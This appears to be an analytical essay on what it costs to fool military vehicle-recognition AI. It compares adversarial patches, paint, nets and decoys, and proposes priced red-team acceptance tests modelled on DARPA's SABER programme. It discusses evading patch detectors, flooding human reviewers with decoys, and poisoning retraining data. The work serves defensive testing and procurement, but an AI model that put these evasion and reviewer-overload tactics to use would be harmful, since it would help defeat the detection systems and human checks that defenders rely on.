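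An attacker who knows about a defence can design against it, for instance by making the optimiser lower the patch detector's score as well as the vehicle's. They could also keep the old pattern, so knowing about the defence can't make their best result worse. Under the same test conditions, an informed attacker should therefore achieve at least 70 percent against any of those eight defences. Avoiding the patch detector may force them to accept a weaker pattern, but only if the defence worked against the old one.

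RAND's retrained radar detector recovered nearly all of its lost precision, but the test used the same kind of reflector in the same position, at the centre of the vehicle. An attacker who knew this could move the reflector, add more or build a bigger one.

Detecting a patch can help the defender even if the truck it hides remains undetected, because the defender then knows where to look. Attackers could respond by laying cheap printed patches in empty fields as decoys.

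### What human review catches

A reviewer can check a suspicious report against older pictures, tracks on the ground or another sensor, and will easily recognise many things that confuse a detector. However, Zhang and colleagues note that a layperson probably couldn't tell vehicles apart in radar pictures, so reviewing radar reports takes specialists.

Reviewers who see only the software's reports can't catch a successful patch, because the software doesn't report the object it hides. A defender can partly fix this by having a person check cases where the sensors disagree, such as when the software detects a truck in the thermal image but not in the ordinary camera's image. The defender then doesn't have to choose between accepting a detection from any sensor and requiring all sensors to agree, but the reviewers have more work.

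Decoys can help an attacker even when human reviewers recognise them, because checking them takes time. Suppose six reviewers each work eight hours a day and spend four minutes on each report, so together they can check 720 a day. The detector normally sends them 600. If decoys add 240 more, 120 reports go unchecked that day, even if the reviewers recognise every decoy they look at. When reports are checked in random order, an average of one in seven reports of real vehicles waits until the next day. If decoys add only 100 reports, the team can check them all, and the attacker only uses up some of the reviewers' spare time.

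Those 240 reports could come from 24 decoys that drones film ten times a day. Software that remembers rejected objects would cut the reports to 24, unless the attacker moved the decoys. Moving an inflatable tank costs $10 to $20 in labour under the earlier assumptions, while four minutes of a reviewer's time costs about $3 at $50 an hour. Moving decoys just to waste reviewers' time is therefore not worth the money until the queue is full, when each extra report can delay the discovery of a real vehicle.

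Reviewers can also look for patches by checking random frames in which the software reported nothing. If one such frame in 1,000 contains a hidden truck and they check 500 frames a day, they have a 39 percent chance each day of finding at least one. At a minute per frame, this would take one reviewer more than eight hours a day. They would find the first truck after about two days on average, and the defender could then start retraining the software. Checking only 50 frames a day would take 50 minutes, but finding the first truck would take about 20 days on average.

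## Comparing the three methods on one cost scale

A cheap patch that rarely works can cost more for each vehicle it hides than an expensive wrap that usually works. To compare them, divide what an army spends on each vehicle by the share of vehicles the pattern hides:

cost per vehicle hidden = (F/N + m) / p

As before, F is the cost of design and access to the model, and N is the number of vehicles. The material and labour for one vehicle cost m, and p is the net attack success, measured against a plain object of the same size.

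### Working the formula

The prices in these examples are illustrative. F is $20,000, which buys 200 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. m is $300, enough to print and fit a 2-metre roof patch and clean it now and then. The two success rates come from simulations by Shrestha and colleagues. Their printable decal had a net success rate of about 12 percent against the segmentation model SegFormer-B0, and their best result against any object detector was 2.6 percent.

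| Vehicles | Net success | Spent per vehicle | Cost per vehicle hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | $500 | About $4,200 |
| 10 | 12% | $2,300 | About $19,200 |
| 100 | 2.6% | $500 | About $19,200 |
| 1,000 | 2.6% | $320 | About $12,300 |

An army with ten vehicles can lower its cost per hidden vehicle by putting the same design on more of them. If the pattern is weak, though, the cost stays high even in an enormous fleet, at m/p, or about $11,500 per hidden vehicle. The 2.6 percent figure is also optimistic, because that decal used screen colours. The best result against a detector in printable colours was 1.8 percent, which raises the cost per hidden vehicle in a fleet of 100 to $27,800.

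The success rate, p, affects the result more than the design cost, F. For 100 vehicles at 12 percent, halving F saves a fifth of the cost, while doubling p saves half. But p also has the weakest evidence of any input. If p is at most 13.3 percent, the upper bound from Shrestha and colleagues' scale models, hiding a vehicle would cost at least $3,800. The looser bound of 35 percent lowers that minimum to about $1,400. The cost has no maximum because p could be zero, as it apparently was for Hartnett and colleagues' desert patches.

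"Hidden" here means hidden from one look. If a drone gets three independent looks and the truck has to escape all of them, its chance of staying hidden falls from 12 percent to 0.17 percent, and the cost rises from $4,200 to about $290,000.

### How many patterns an army needs

If an army has to replace its pattern, the cost per vehicle hidden is multiplied by the number of patterns it needs over the period. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack works only once if the defender discovers it, because retraining a model against a known example is easy. If each pattern lasts five days, the army needs six a month, and the cost per vehicle hidden rises from $4,200 to about $25,000.

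Using several patterns at once is cheaper because each vehicle still carries only one, so only F grows. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) describes a library of 24 patches for hiding cars, vans, trucks and buses from drones. Most significantly reduced detection of the vehicles, but most were also easier to detect than the vehicles. The patch detector mostly missed two black-and-white patches because they looked so different from the patches in its training set. Variety might therefore keep a pattern effective for longer, but the paper does not establish how large a library would have to be.

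If each design cost $20,000, using 24 designs would raise the cost per vehicle hidden to $42,500 for a fleet of 100 and $6,500 for a fleet of 1,000. Later designs should cost much less than the first because the software already works. Adhikari and colleagues, the Dutch team, would spend only about $30 on processor time for each aircraft patch.

A patch detector can undo these savings. If it finds 80 percent of the patches and the defender then checks those places, only a fifth of the hidden vehicles stay hidden. The cost per vehicle that stays hidden rises from $4,200 to about $20,800.

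### What a decoy costs per day

A decoy doesn't hide anything, so it needs another unit. An effective day is a day on which the enemy takes the decoy for a real vehicle:

cost per effective day = price / (days of use × chance that the enemy accepts it as real)

A $10,000 inflatable that lasts 20 days and has a 50 percent chance of fooling the enemy costs $1,000 per effective day. A crude $500 hull that lasts as long costs $250, even with only a 10 percent chance. Moving each decoy once a day adds about $15 a day in labour, which raises the cost per effective day by 3 percent for the inflatable and 60 percent for the hull. The lifetimes and chances in these examples are guesses.

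The formula suits a decoy meant to keep an enemy watching the wrong place, because such a decoy is more useful the longer it lasts. It is misleading for a decoy meant to draw fire. If a $3 million missile destroys the $10,000 inflatable on its second day, the cost per effective day is $10,000, ten times the original figure, even though this is close to the best result the owner could hope for.

War on the Rocks judges a decoy by whether the enemy spends more attacking it than the owner spent making it, and by whether it gives the owner more freedom to act. A decoy that costs more than the drones it draws can therefore still be worth buying if, for example, it opens a safer route for real vehicles.

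### Why price can't rank hiding against faking

The benefit of spending $4,200 to hide a vehicle or $1,000 a day on a decoy depends on whether the enemy is short of targets or short of weapons, so an army can't choose between them on price alone.

Suppose an army has 20 trucks in one area. It can put patches on all of them, which would hide 12 percent of the trucks, or set up 20 decoys, ten of which the enemy would mistake for trucks. The enemy finds every truck without a working patch, never attacks the same target twice and destroys whatever it attacks.

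| Enemy's strikes | Trucks lost with no deception | Trucks lost with patches | Trucks lost with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 20 | 17.6 | 20 |

If the enemy has ten strikes, it still sees more trucks than it can hit even with the patches, so they save none. The decoys spread the ten strikes over 30 apparent targets and save about three trucks. If the enemy has 40 strikes, it can hit everything it sees, so the decoys save no trucks and the patches save 2.4 on average. The patches cost $26,000 and the decoys cost $200,000.

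Neither cost formula includes the time the enemy spends checking decoys. This checking can delay the discovery of a real launcher even if the enemy never strikes a decoy.

Deception that provokes a reaction can also produce information. At Pokrovsk, the fake radio call described in War on the Rocks drew Russian soldiers out of a bunker, which showed the Ukrainians that the enemy held the trench. Similarly, when a decoy is struck, its owner learns that someone took it for a real target. If nobody attacks a patched truck, its crew can't tell whether the patch worked.

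### The methods side by side

| | Computed patterns | Conventional camouflage | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | A good idea of the kind of model and its input pictures | None | None, but the builder must know which sensors to expect |
| Fixed cost | $20,000 assumed, mostly skilled labour | Close to zero for improvised paint | Close to zero for bought decoys |
| Unit cost | $300 for a roof patch, about $2,200 for a wrap (assumed) | $200 for paint, $30 a day for a cover (assumed) | $30 to $100,000 (reported) |
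| Sensors affected | Usually one; special materials can affect two | Visible light for paint; also heat and radar for multispectral covers | Those whose signatures it reproduces |
| Visibility to people | Usually high | Low for nets, high for stripes | High by design |
| Pattern lifetime | Until the defender notices and retrains | Limited mainly by wear for nets; possibly weeks for unusual paint | Until the enemy destroys it or learns to recognise it |
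| Quality of evidence | Many digital tests, few printed trials from the air, mixed results | Few tests against detectors | Sellers' claims, reported strikes, older trials with people |

Designers have tried to make computed patterns less visible to people, but this tends to weaken them. Yan and colleagues say people easily notice existing adversarial camouflage, and they designed their clothing pattern to mislead people as well as software. Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, maximised the detector's error while limiting how noticeable a patch's colours could be. The small aircraft patch by Adhikari and colleagues lost 70 percent of its advantage over random noise when made in muted colours.

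The evidence looks much stronger for whole-vehicle patterns than for roof patches, but much of it comes from toy-sized cars. Liang and colleagues printed their patterns for 1:24 model cars. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested patterns on reflective film on a 1:18 model car and reports success rates of 66 to 73 percent against three groups of image-recognition models.

### Are conventional methods really cheaper?

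Zhang and colleagues claim that conventional techniques are often cheaper than computed attacks, but give no prices to support this. They advise the Pentagon to estimate what an attack would cost an adversary, an estimate their own argument lacks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* makes a similar point about attacks that fail outside the laboratory, but it cites Zhang and colleagues for it, so its support is only partly independent.

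One way to test the claim is to calculate how well each method would have to work to match the roof patch's unrounded cost of $4,167 per vehicle hidden. The wrap's price includes its share of the design cost and some cleaning.

| Method | Spent per vehicle | Net success needed |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised paint | $200 | 5% |
| Roof patch, 100 vehicles | $500 | 12% |
| Cover for 30 days | $900 | 22% |
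| Full wrap, 100 vehicles | $2,400 | 58% |
| Cover for 90 days | $2,700 | 65% |

Paint has to hide a truck in only one look out of 20, so the claim holds for paint if the paint has even a small real effect. The claim is less secure for covers, because soldiers have to put them on and take them off every day, while a patch stays in place. If one patch worked for 90 days, a cover would have to hide the truck in 65 percent of looks to compete. If the army needed a new patch every 30 days, 22 percent would again be enough. A cover that conceals most of a parked truck could plausibly achieve that, but it does nothing on the road, where the patch still has some chance of working.

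The full wrap could be cheaper than the roof patch, at about $3,600 per vehicle hidden if it succeeds 66 percent of the time. But that rate comes from the 1:18 model and includes any effect a plain wrap would have, so it probably overstates what the computed pattern would add on a real road.

### The strongest case for patches

Large parked aircraft are the best candidates for a patch. Adhikari and colleagues point out that a crew can't quickly cover one with a net, and that its outline may remain recognisable even then. Covering a 30-metre square takes 900 square metres of netting, whereas their small patch would measure 9 square metres. At the prices assumed earlier, that patch costs $320 to print and fit. If 20 aircraft share the cost of the design, the total is $1,320 each.

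If each aircraft is worth $30 million and the enemy destroys one in every 100 that it detects, hiding an aircraft once is worth $300,000. The patch then pays for itself if it works 0.44 percent of the time, so its price is hardly a reason not to try it. But a bright patch could also attract human attention. If that raises the chance of losing the aircraft by a tenth of a percentage point, it adds $30,000 to the expected loss, more than 20 times the cost of the patch.

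Zhang and colleagues partly agree about aircraft, because they consider patches feasible for high-value targets that rarely move. But they object that a patch might have to be the size of a football field to work at long range, and they doubt that anyone would keep repainting it if the defender could detect it within days. An American football field covers about 5,350 square metres, which would take $160,000 of vinyl.

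A patch doesn't need to be that large just because the camera is far away. If a long lens shows an 8-metre truck as 80 pixels long, it shows a 2-metre patch on the roof as 20 pixels wide, whatever the distance. The objection is stronger when a detector can recognise the truck at only 16 pixels long, because the patch is then 4 pixels wide and has almost no room for a pattern.

Decoys are another alternative for aircraft. For the $20,000 design cost, an army could buy 40 inflatable jets at $500 each, about the price of the cheapest models TechRadar mentions. According to El Español, Chinese suppliers also advertise camouflage shelters that give off heat so that empty ones seem to hold equipment. An air force could put real aircraft in some of them and leave the rest empty. Neither purchase would require knowledge of the enemy's recognition model, but no published test shows how well the shelters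 work.

Patches also become more competitive as a fleet grows. The original formula is strict because it includes the cost of the computed pattern's vinyl but doesn't count vehicles that plain vinyl would have hidden anyway as successes. A buyer choosing between a plain decal and a computed one should divide each one's full cost by its raw success rate. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, those rates against YOLOv8n were 3.7 percent for the plain decal and 6.3 percent for the computed one in screen colours.

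| Vehicles | Plain decal, cost per vehicle hidden | Computed decal, cost per vehicle hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $8,100 | $36,500 |
| 100 | $8,100 | $7,900 |
| 1,000 | $8,100 | $5,100 |

On these figures, the design pays for itself at about 100 vehicles. But in printable colours the computed decal succeeded only 4.1 percent of the time, and the cost at 1,000 vehicles would be $7,800, barely less than for the plain decal. A design that works on several types of vehicle would help an army reach such numbers. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* reports that a pattern designed for an SUV also worked well on a sports car and a minibus.

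A computed pattern adds the least cost when an army is going to repaint its trucks anyway, because it would pay for the paint and labour regardless. In a fleet of 1,000, the design then adds $20 per truck. If the pattern hid an extra 2.6 percent of trucks, each additional truck hidden would cost about $770. If the more complicated design also required another $50 of labour per truck, each additional truck hidden would cost about $2,700.

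The army would probably want camouflage colours, so that the paint also fooled human observers. If muted colours weakened the pattern as much as they weakened the aircraft patch, the $2,700 cost would rise to about $9,000. A computed pattern therefore makes most financial sense when a large fleet is already due for repainting, if the pattern still works in the colours the army would choose anyway.

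## How an acceptance test can put a price on deception

Most of the comparison above rests on assumed prices and on success rates that researchers measured against detectors they chose. An army about to buy a recognition system can get better numbers by paying a team to fool the system. The team gets a fixed budget, tries whatever it likes and records how much it had spent when the system stopped meeting its requirement. The obvious time to do this is during the acceptance test, which the system has to pass anyway before the buyer takes delivery or fields it.

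An ordinary acceptance test might require a recall of at least 0.80. A test that accounts for the cost of deception would add a condition, such as "against any deception that costs less than $1,000 per vehicle". A supplier could then fail because its detector is poor or because fooling it costs too little.

### How SABER scores an attack

DARPA's SABER programme, which tests attacks on the military's own AI, already counts the attacker's time and money. The call for bids, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), defines a score for the red team, the group that plays the enemy:

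ARTE = 1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C)

ARTE stands for AI red team effectiveness. P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so a vehicle that slows from 20 to 15 kilometres an hour has a P of 0.75. T and C are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to one (Bastian, 2025, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation by the programme's manager). A quick, cheap and damaging attack makes the denominator small and the score high.

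DARPA planned two nine-month exercises, each with four week-long experiments. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. The first experiment of each exercise uses existing tools to set a baseline, and DARPA expects the red team to score 10, 20 and 40 percent above it in months three, six and nine. These are targets for the attackers, so a buyer can't use them to determine how well a vehicle has to resist.

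The red team gets no passwords, pre-installed backdoors or model weights before it attacks. It may break into a computer to steal the weights, but it can't just hijack the steering, because the attack has to work through the AI. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the exercises will try white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box access. This probably means that the team starts without the weights and gets more information in some runs, so that DARPA can see how much the information helps. The answers to bidders also state that research and computing both count towards the red team's score.

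### Why the score isn't a price

ARTE suits a programme that compares attacks, but a buyer would have trouble using it. With equal weights, an attack that halves a vehicle's speed for half the maximum time and half the maximum cost scores 1/0.5, or 2. If spending nothing counts as zero, doing nothing scores 3, so it ranks above the attack. Weighting performance more heavily fixes this case. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the attack still scores 2 and doing nothing scores 1.25. But the ranking then depends on a choice of weights that has little to do with the vehicle.

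The score can also rise without the attack doing more damage. With equal weights, an attack with a P of 0.9 and a T and C of 0.6 each scores 1.43. If the red team halves the time and the cost but the vehicle slows down no more than before, the score rises to 2.0, the 40 percent gain that DARPA wants by month nine.

The inverse of the score is its denominator, which grows when an attack does less harm, takes longer or costs more. A high value should therefore mean a safer system, but Bastian calls the inverse a proxy for operational security risk, which is backwards if taken literally. Scores from the two exercises also won't be comparable, because DARPA may change the weights between them and will scale time and cost from each exercise's own baseline.

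Still, the programme collects the data needed to calculate a price. If DARPA keeps the dollars, hours and performance for each attack, and not just the combined score, anyone with access to the records can work out the cheapest attack that did a given amount of harm.

Outsiders may not be able to do so for a while. Bidders were told to plan for a start in early November 2025, which would have put the first exercise between March and November 2026, but contracts were still being announced that spring. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February, and Kitware (2026), a software company that will develop physical attacks, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any exercise results yet. Participants need a Secret clearance,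 so the most useful results may never be published.

### What official testing lacked

The Pentagon has a much more settled routine for testing cybersecurity. Its test guidebook sets out six phases, from understanding the requirements to an adversarial assessment. In March 2025 Bastian, who was making the case for his own programme but was also well placed to know, reported that AI security had no equivalent red-team phases. He said that no defence organisation had proper guidelines for certifying and employing AI red teams, and that the department had nowhere for such a team to combine physical, digital and cyber attacks.

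SABER could change official testing more than its modest contracts suggest, because DARPA wants to hand the work to organisations including the Pentagon's office for operational testing. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian says he wants the programme to influence how the department acquires, tests, fields and maintains AI systems. Acceptance tests could then include a cost figure, though DARPA would first have to turn a score for attackers into a requirement for suppliers.

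### Terms to fix before the test

A price is meaningful only with the conditions under which the testers measured it. The settings below are an invented example for a system that looks for supply trucks.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Mission | Find trucks on roads in daylight, in one pass at 100 metres |
| Sensor | One colour camera |
| Minimum recall | 0.80 |
| Minimum precision | 0.70 |
| Opponent's fleet | 100 trucks, which share the cost of any design |
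| Budget tiers | $100, $1,000 and $3,000 per truck |
| Access to the model | None in one series, full weights in another |

The test requires a minimum precision because a supplier could otherwise pass by setting the confidence threshold so low that the system reports every shed. The supplier should also have to keep the same threshold throughout. If it could use a low threshold when the testers hide trucks and a high one when they put out decoys, it would pass the two tests with settings no operator could use at the same time.

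Testers have to count what reaches the user, which isn't always what the model reports. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complains that security work has concentrated on the model, although an enemy can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors and the data links. Later steps can also correct the model's errors or add new ones. A tracker might recover a truck that the detector lost for a few frames, and a hurried reviewer might discard a correct report.

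Fleet size can move a pattern into a different tier. The roof patch priced earlier falls into the $1,000 tier for a fleet of 100 trucks but the $3,000 tier for a fleet of ten. A buyer who expects to face small units should say so, or the test will understate what computed patterns cost that opponent.

The attacker's access to the model works better as a test condition than as part of the attack's price, because nobody can sensibly price espionage. Suppose a $1,000 attack leaves recall at 0.84 when the testers know nothing about the model and at 0.78 when they have its weights. The system then meets its requirement only while the weights stay secret, and the buyer knows how far a leak would lower recall. If the supplier has fielded an unmodified public model, everyone has access to the weights, so testing without them is pointless.

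### Letting the testers choose

Within each tier, the team should be free to use paint, mud, branches, nets, plain vinyl, computed patterns, decoys or any mixture. A test that specifies the method measures only the price of that method, and an opponent will use a cheaper one if it exists. SABER's planners seem to have a similar range in mind, since one of Bastian's slides illustrates a decoy and camouflage used against an infrared target-recognition system.

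Researchers use size-matched controls to separate a pattern's effect from that of covering part of the truck. In an acceptance test, raw recall decides whether the system passes, because a missed truck matters to the buyer whatever the cause, but the controls are still needed to work out the price of deception. If a computed decal lowers recall to 0.75 and a plain grey one of the same size lowers it to 0.78, and the system fails the test with either decal, the opponent can skip the design work. The price then falls from $500 per truck to $170, which covers vinyl and fitting.

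The test needs the second requirement to account for decoys, because recall doesn't change when a system reports trucks that aren't there. If a system correctly reports 90 of 100 real trucks and makes ten false reports, its precision is 0.90. If it also mistakes 60 percent of decoys for trucks, 48 decoys add about 29 false reports and lower its precision to just under 0.70. At $500 each, those decoys cost $24,000, or $240 for each real truck. In the $100-per-truck tier, the opponent could afford only 20 decoys, and precision would fall only to about 0.80.

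The testers also have to record hours and skills separately from purchases. An attack that takes $50 of material and three hours of work per truck costs $350 if the work needs an engineer at $100 an hour, but $95 if a soldier at $15 an hour can do it, which moves it from the $1,000 tier to the $100 tier. With the hours on record, a later reader who disagrees with the wages can recalculate the total.

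The price should also include failed attempts. If the testers paint eight schemes on one truck at $200 each before they find one that works, the search costs $1,600, or $16 per truck across a fleet of 100. An army that copies the working scheme from a photograph avoids this cost.

### Reading the price curve

Let q(b) be the lowest recall the testers can cause by spending b or less per truck. The price curve plots q(b) against b. It can only fall or stay level as b increases, because a team with $1,000 can still use a $100 method. The price of deception is the smallest b at which q(b) drops below the required recall.

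Here is how the results might look for the truck-finding system.

| Budget per truck | Lowest recall with computed patterns only | Lowest recall with any method | Best method overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.90 | None |
| $100 | 0.89 | 0.88 | Mud and branches |
| $1,000 | 0.84 | 0.71 | Striped paint |
| $3,000 | 0.76 | 0.67 | Striped paint and a net over the cargo |

The system met its requirement after attackers spent $100 and failed after they spent $1,000, so the measured price lies between the two. Interpolating a single figure would be a mistake. A straight line between the points crosses 0.80 at about $520 on an ordinary scale and about $300 on a logarithmic one, but nobody tested an attack at either price. Each attack method becomes affordable at a particular budget, and for one of them that may be $110.

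According to the accounts, striped paint cost $200 per truck, so the price of deception is at most $200, plus the $16 for the search. If the difference matters to the buyer, the testers could spend another day trying attacks that cost between $100 and $200.

If the team had tested only computed patterns, the system would have passed at $1,000 and failed at $3,000, when the team could afford a full wrap. A buyer who required resistance to attacks costing up to $1,000 would have accepted a system that $200 of paint defeats. This mistake is easy to make because most published tests use computed patterns.

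Each recall figure also has a margin of error. If the testers make 100 independent passes per tier, 88 detections give a 95 percent range of about 0.80 to 0.93, and 71 give 0.62 to 0.79. These ranges barely separate the two results from the requirement. With 50 passes, a measured recall of 0.88 would have a range of 0.76 to 0.94.

Filming the same trucks repeatedly gives less information than filming a new truck each time. If the testers film 20 trucks five times each, and results for the same truck have a correlation of 0.25, the 100 passes carry about as much information as 50 independent ones. Shrestha and colleagues had a severe form of this problem, with 2,534 views but only three vehicles in their simulated test. They based their confidence intervals on the vehicles, so an interval could exclude zero only if the effect held for all three, however many views they added.

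Testers make a subtler error when they try many attacks and keep the worst result. Suppose true recall is 0.85 under each of ten attacks, and the testers measure each attack over 50 passes. The lowest of the ten measurements will be about 0.77 on average, and a sound system will fail by bad luck. The testers can avoid this by using trial runs to choose the most promising attack, then measuring it again on fresh passes.

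The test should also use the same set of views for every attack. Shrestha and colleagues scored earlier runs on four different subsets of their pictures, found that the rates weren't comparable, and rescored nearly everything on the full set. In a field test, this means flying the same routes at the same times of day for every method, which is tedious but far less work than arguing about the result afterwards.

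Testing three tiers at two access levels, with 100 passes for each combination, takes 600 passes. At ten minutes per pass, that is 100 hours of flying, not counting controls. One drone flying ten hours a day couldn't finish in a week-long event like SABER's, but two could.

### When no attack succeeds

Testers often end a day without having fooled the system once, and the supplier will want to call this proof of immunity. How much it proves depends on the number of trials. If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5 percent chance of this is

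p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true success rate were above the upper bound, the test would have had a more than 95 percent chance of producing at least one success. The bound falls slowly as trials are added.

| Trials without a success | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 34.8% |
| 21 | 13.3% |
| 26 | 10.9% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The 21 failed trials come from Shrestha and colleagues' scale-model test. If no trial succeeds, 59 is the smallest number of trials that brings the bound under 5 percent. One success in 59 trials raises the bound to 7.8 percent, and the testers would then need 93 trials in total, with no further successes, to bring it back under 5 percent.

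A buyer can calculate the number of trials needed from the required recall. The truck-finding system has a clean recall of 0.90. If an attack hides a share s of the trucks the system would normally find, recall falls to 0.90 × (1 − s), which is below the required 0.80 when s exceeds 11.1 percent. Twenty-one failed attacks are too few to rule that out, because the success rate could still be 13.3 percent, which would leave a recall of 0.78. Twenty-six failed attacks are enough to rule it out. The calculation treats the clean recall as exactly 0.90, so a cautious buyer would ask for more trials.

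A truck can count as a trial only if the system finds it without the attack. Shrestha and colleagues treat the attack's success rate as undefined, not zero, when the model found nothing in the clean pictures. Without this rule, a detector that rarely finds trucks could seem resistant to deception, because an attack would have few chances to succeed. With a clean recall of 0.90, the testers need about 66 pairs of passes, each with one pass under attack and one without, to get 59 pairs that count.

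The buyer's requirement concerns trucks found, so lower confidence scores don't make up for a day of failures. In the 21 pairs of the scale-model test, the decal had no effect on the number found. The detector's confidence fell by 0.024 on average, and the 95 percent interval excluded zero, but nearly all of the fall came from one of seven camera positions. Without that position, the average fall was 0.003.

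The bound applies only to the attack and conditions tested. Fifty-nine failed attempts with a striped truck at noon don't bound the success rate of a camouflage net at dusk or of a better stripe pattern.

### What price to ask for

A buyer can set the minimum cost of a successful attack based on how much the deception would save the opponent. If a truck is worth $100,000 and one detection in 20 leads to its loss, each detection costs the opponent $5,000 on average. An attack that lowers recall from 0.90 to 0.80 prevents one detection in every ten passes, saving the opponent $500 per pass. If the attack lasts ten passes before the defender retrains the model, it is worth $5,000 per truck. A system that resists every attack that costs less than $1,000 would therefore still be worth attacking.

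If no supplier can reach $5,000, the buyer may have to choose between flawed products, and the price curve helps with that as well. Suppose system A has a recall of 0.92 on plain trucks and 0.71 on striped ones, while system B has 0.87 on both. A scores higher on an ordinary test, but B finds more trucks if more than about 24 percent of the opponent's trucks have stripes. At $200 per truck, the opponent could reach that share quickly.

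For the same reason, a buyer shouldn't judge a detector only by the price of fooling it. A very poor detector could look expensive to fool because it has little recall to lose. The contract has to keep the requirement for performance on clean data alongside the requirement for that price.

### Measuring again after retraining

A supplier whose system fails because of stripes will retrain it on striped trucks. If the testers then bring back the same trucks, recall might rise to 0.87 and the system would pass, but the result would show only that it had learned to recognize those trucks. RAND's test of its retrained radar detector had the same weakness.

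The second round should therefore start with a new budget and allow new attacks. In the example, the team might spend $200 per truck on a different paint scheme and lower recall to 0.77. The price would still be at most $200, and retraining would have delayed the attackers without providing lasting resistance. If the team can only lower recall to 0.83 with $1,000, the price has risen above $1,000 and the retraining was worth paying for.

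Both rounds have to include plain trucks, because a model can recover on stripes but drop from 0.90 to 0.84 on ordinary paint. The testers should also record how many days and pictures the supplier needed to fix the model, because these determine how long the next attack would keep working in the field.

SABER's exercises will also include a working pipeline for retraining models, which the red team may attack. DARPA told bidders that it will test poisoned data but won't guarantee that the system's owners train on it. An opponent who can slip false pictures into the training set might make the retrained model worse than the old one. If the acceptance test leaves out such attacks, the measured price covers only deception of the sensor.

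### The testers' skill

The most serious objection to a priced requirement is that the result depends on the testers as well as the system. A team that has never painted a truck may spend $1,000 and achieve nothing. DARPA assumes this dependence in SABER, where it expects the red team's score to rise by 40 percent within one exercise as its tools improve.

The success of software-generated patterns depends especially on the skill of the people who make them. The software changes that fixed Shrestha and colleagues' failed run also raised net attack success against a related model from 11.5 to 15.2 percentage points, although the model hadn't changed.

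The objection about skill applies only when a team fails. A team that fools the system for $200 has shown that the price is $200 or less, however skilled the team is. Failure at $1,000 shows only that this team failed, since a more skilled one might have succeeded. A buyer can therefore rely on the upper end of the price range but should be suspicious of the lower end.

Using more teams makes the lower end more reliable. If each team has an even chance of finding a working attack in a tier, three independent teams would all miss it one time in eight. Real teams read the same papers and would overlook some of the same things, so at least one should come from outside the field, perhaps a camouflage unit with no machine-learning experience. The buyer could also test the teams' skill by having them all attack a standard detector first. A team that needs $2,000 to defeat a detector that others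 defeat for $300 isn't ready to certify a system.

### Falling prices

Deception gets cheaper as tools spread, and a successful SABER would speed this up. Bastian ultimately wants an automated tool that takes information about a system and recommends which attacks to use. If such a tool leaked, or others built their own, a design that now takes an engineer 200 hours might take ten.

At $100 an hour, the design would then cost $1,000 instead of $20,000. For a fleet of 1,000 trucks, the cost of a roof patch would fall only from $320 to $301 per truck. For a platoon with ten trucks, it would fall from $2,300 to $400 per truck. Cheap tools help small forces most, and a system that only a large army could afford to fool might become an easy target for a militia. Paint and inflatables cost little to design, so their prices should fall more slowly.

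A measured price should carry a date and an expiry date, because the cost of fooling a system may fall. If it halved every year, a system that cost $1,000 to fool when accepted would cost $250 to fool two years later. A buyer who wanted the cost to be $1,000 after two years would have to require $4,000 at acceptance. Nobody has published a measured rate of decline, so the buyer would have to repeat the test to find the rate. DARPA says its own exercises will be more than one-off checks.

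### Gaming by the supplier

Suppliers will optimise for whatever the contract measures. A supplier who learns that the testers have zebra-striped tarpaulins will train on zebra stripes. The simplest protection is to keep the attacks secret until the test and to change them between suppliers. During SABER's exercises, the red team gets information about the system but has no back-and-forth with its owners. The owners receive feedback, though DARPA says that making the systems more robust is outside the programme.

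The supplier could also deliver a different model from the one it submitted. The buyer can record a fingerprint of the tested file and compare it on delivery, but this conflicts with frequent retraining because every update produces a new file. A workable compromise is to repeat a small part of the test after each update, using the cheapest attack that has succeeded so far and one the supplier hasn't seen. Twenty-six passes without a success would be enough to show that the previously successful attack no longer pushes recall below 0.80, as long as clean recall hasn't dropped.

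A supplier can also cheat in a less obvious way, by negotiating the terms of the test. It might ask for higher assumed wages, a smaller enemy fleet or a tier that ends just below the cost of paint. Each change sounds reasonable but raises the measured price without altering the detector. The buyer should settle these figures before it sees any bids, and the testers should report hours and materials in full so that an independent party can recalculate the price.

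The buyer's own staff may also be tempted to go easy on the system, since an office that has spent years on it won't be eager to pay clever people to break it for $200. That is a reason to give the budget and the choice of testers to someone else, such as an independent test office, and to let that office spend the money without the programme's permission.
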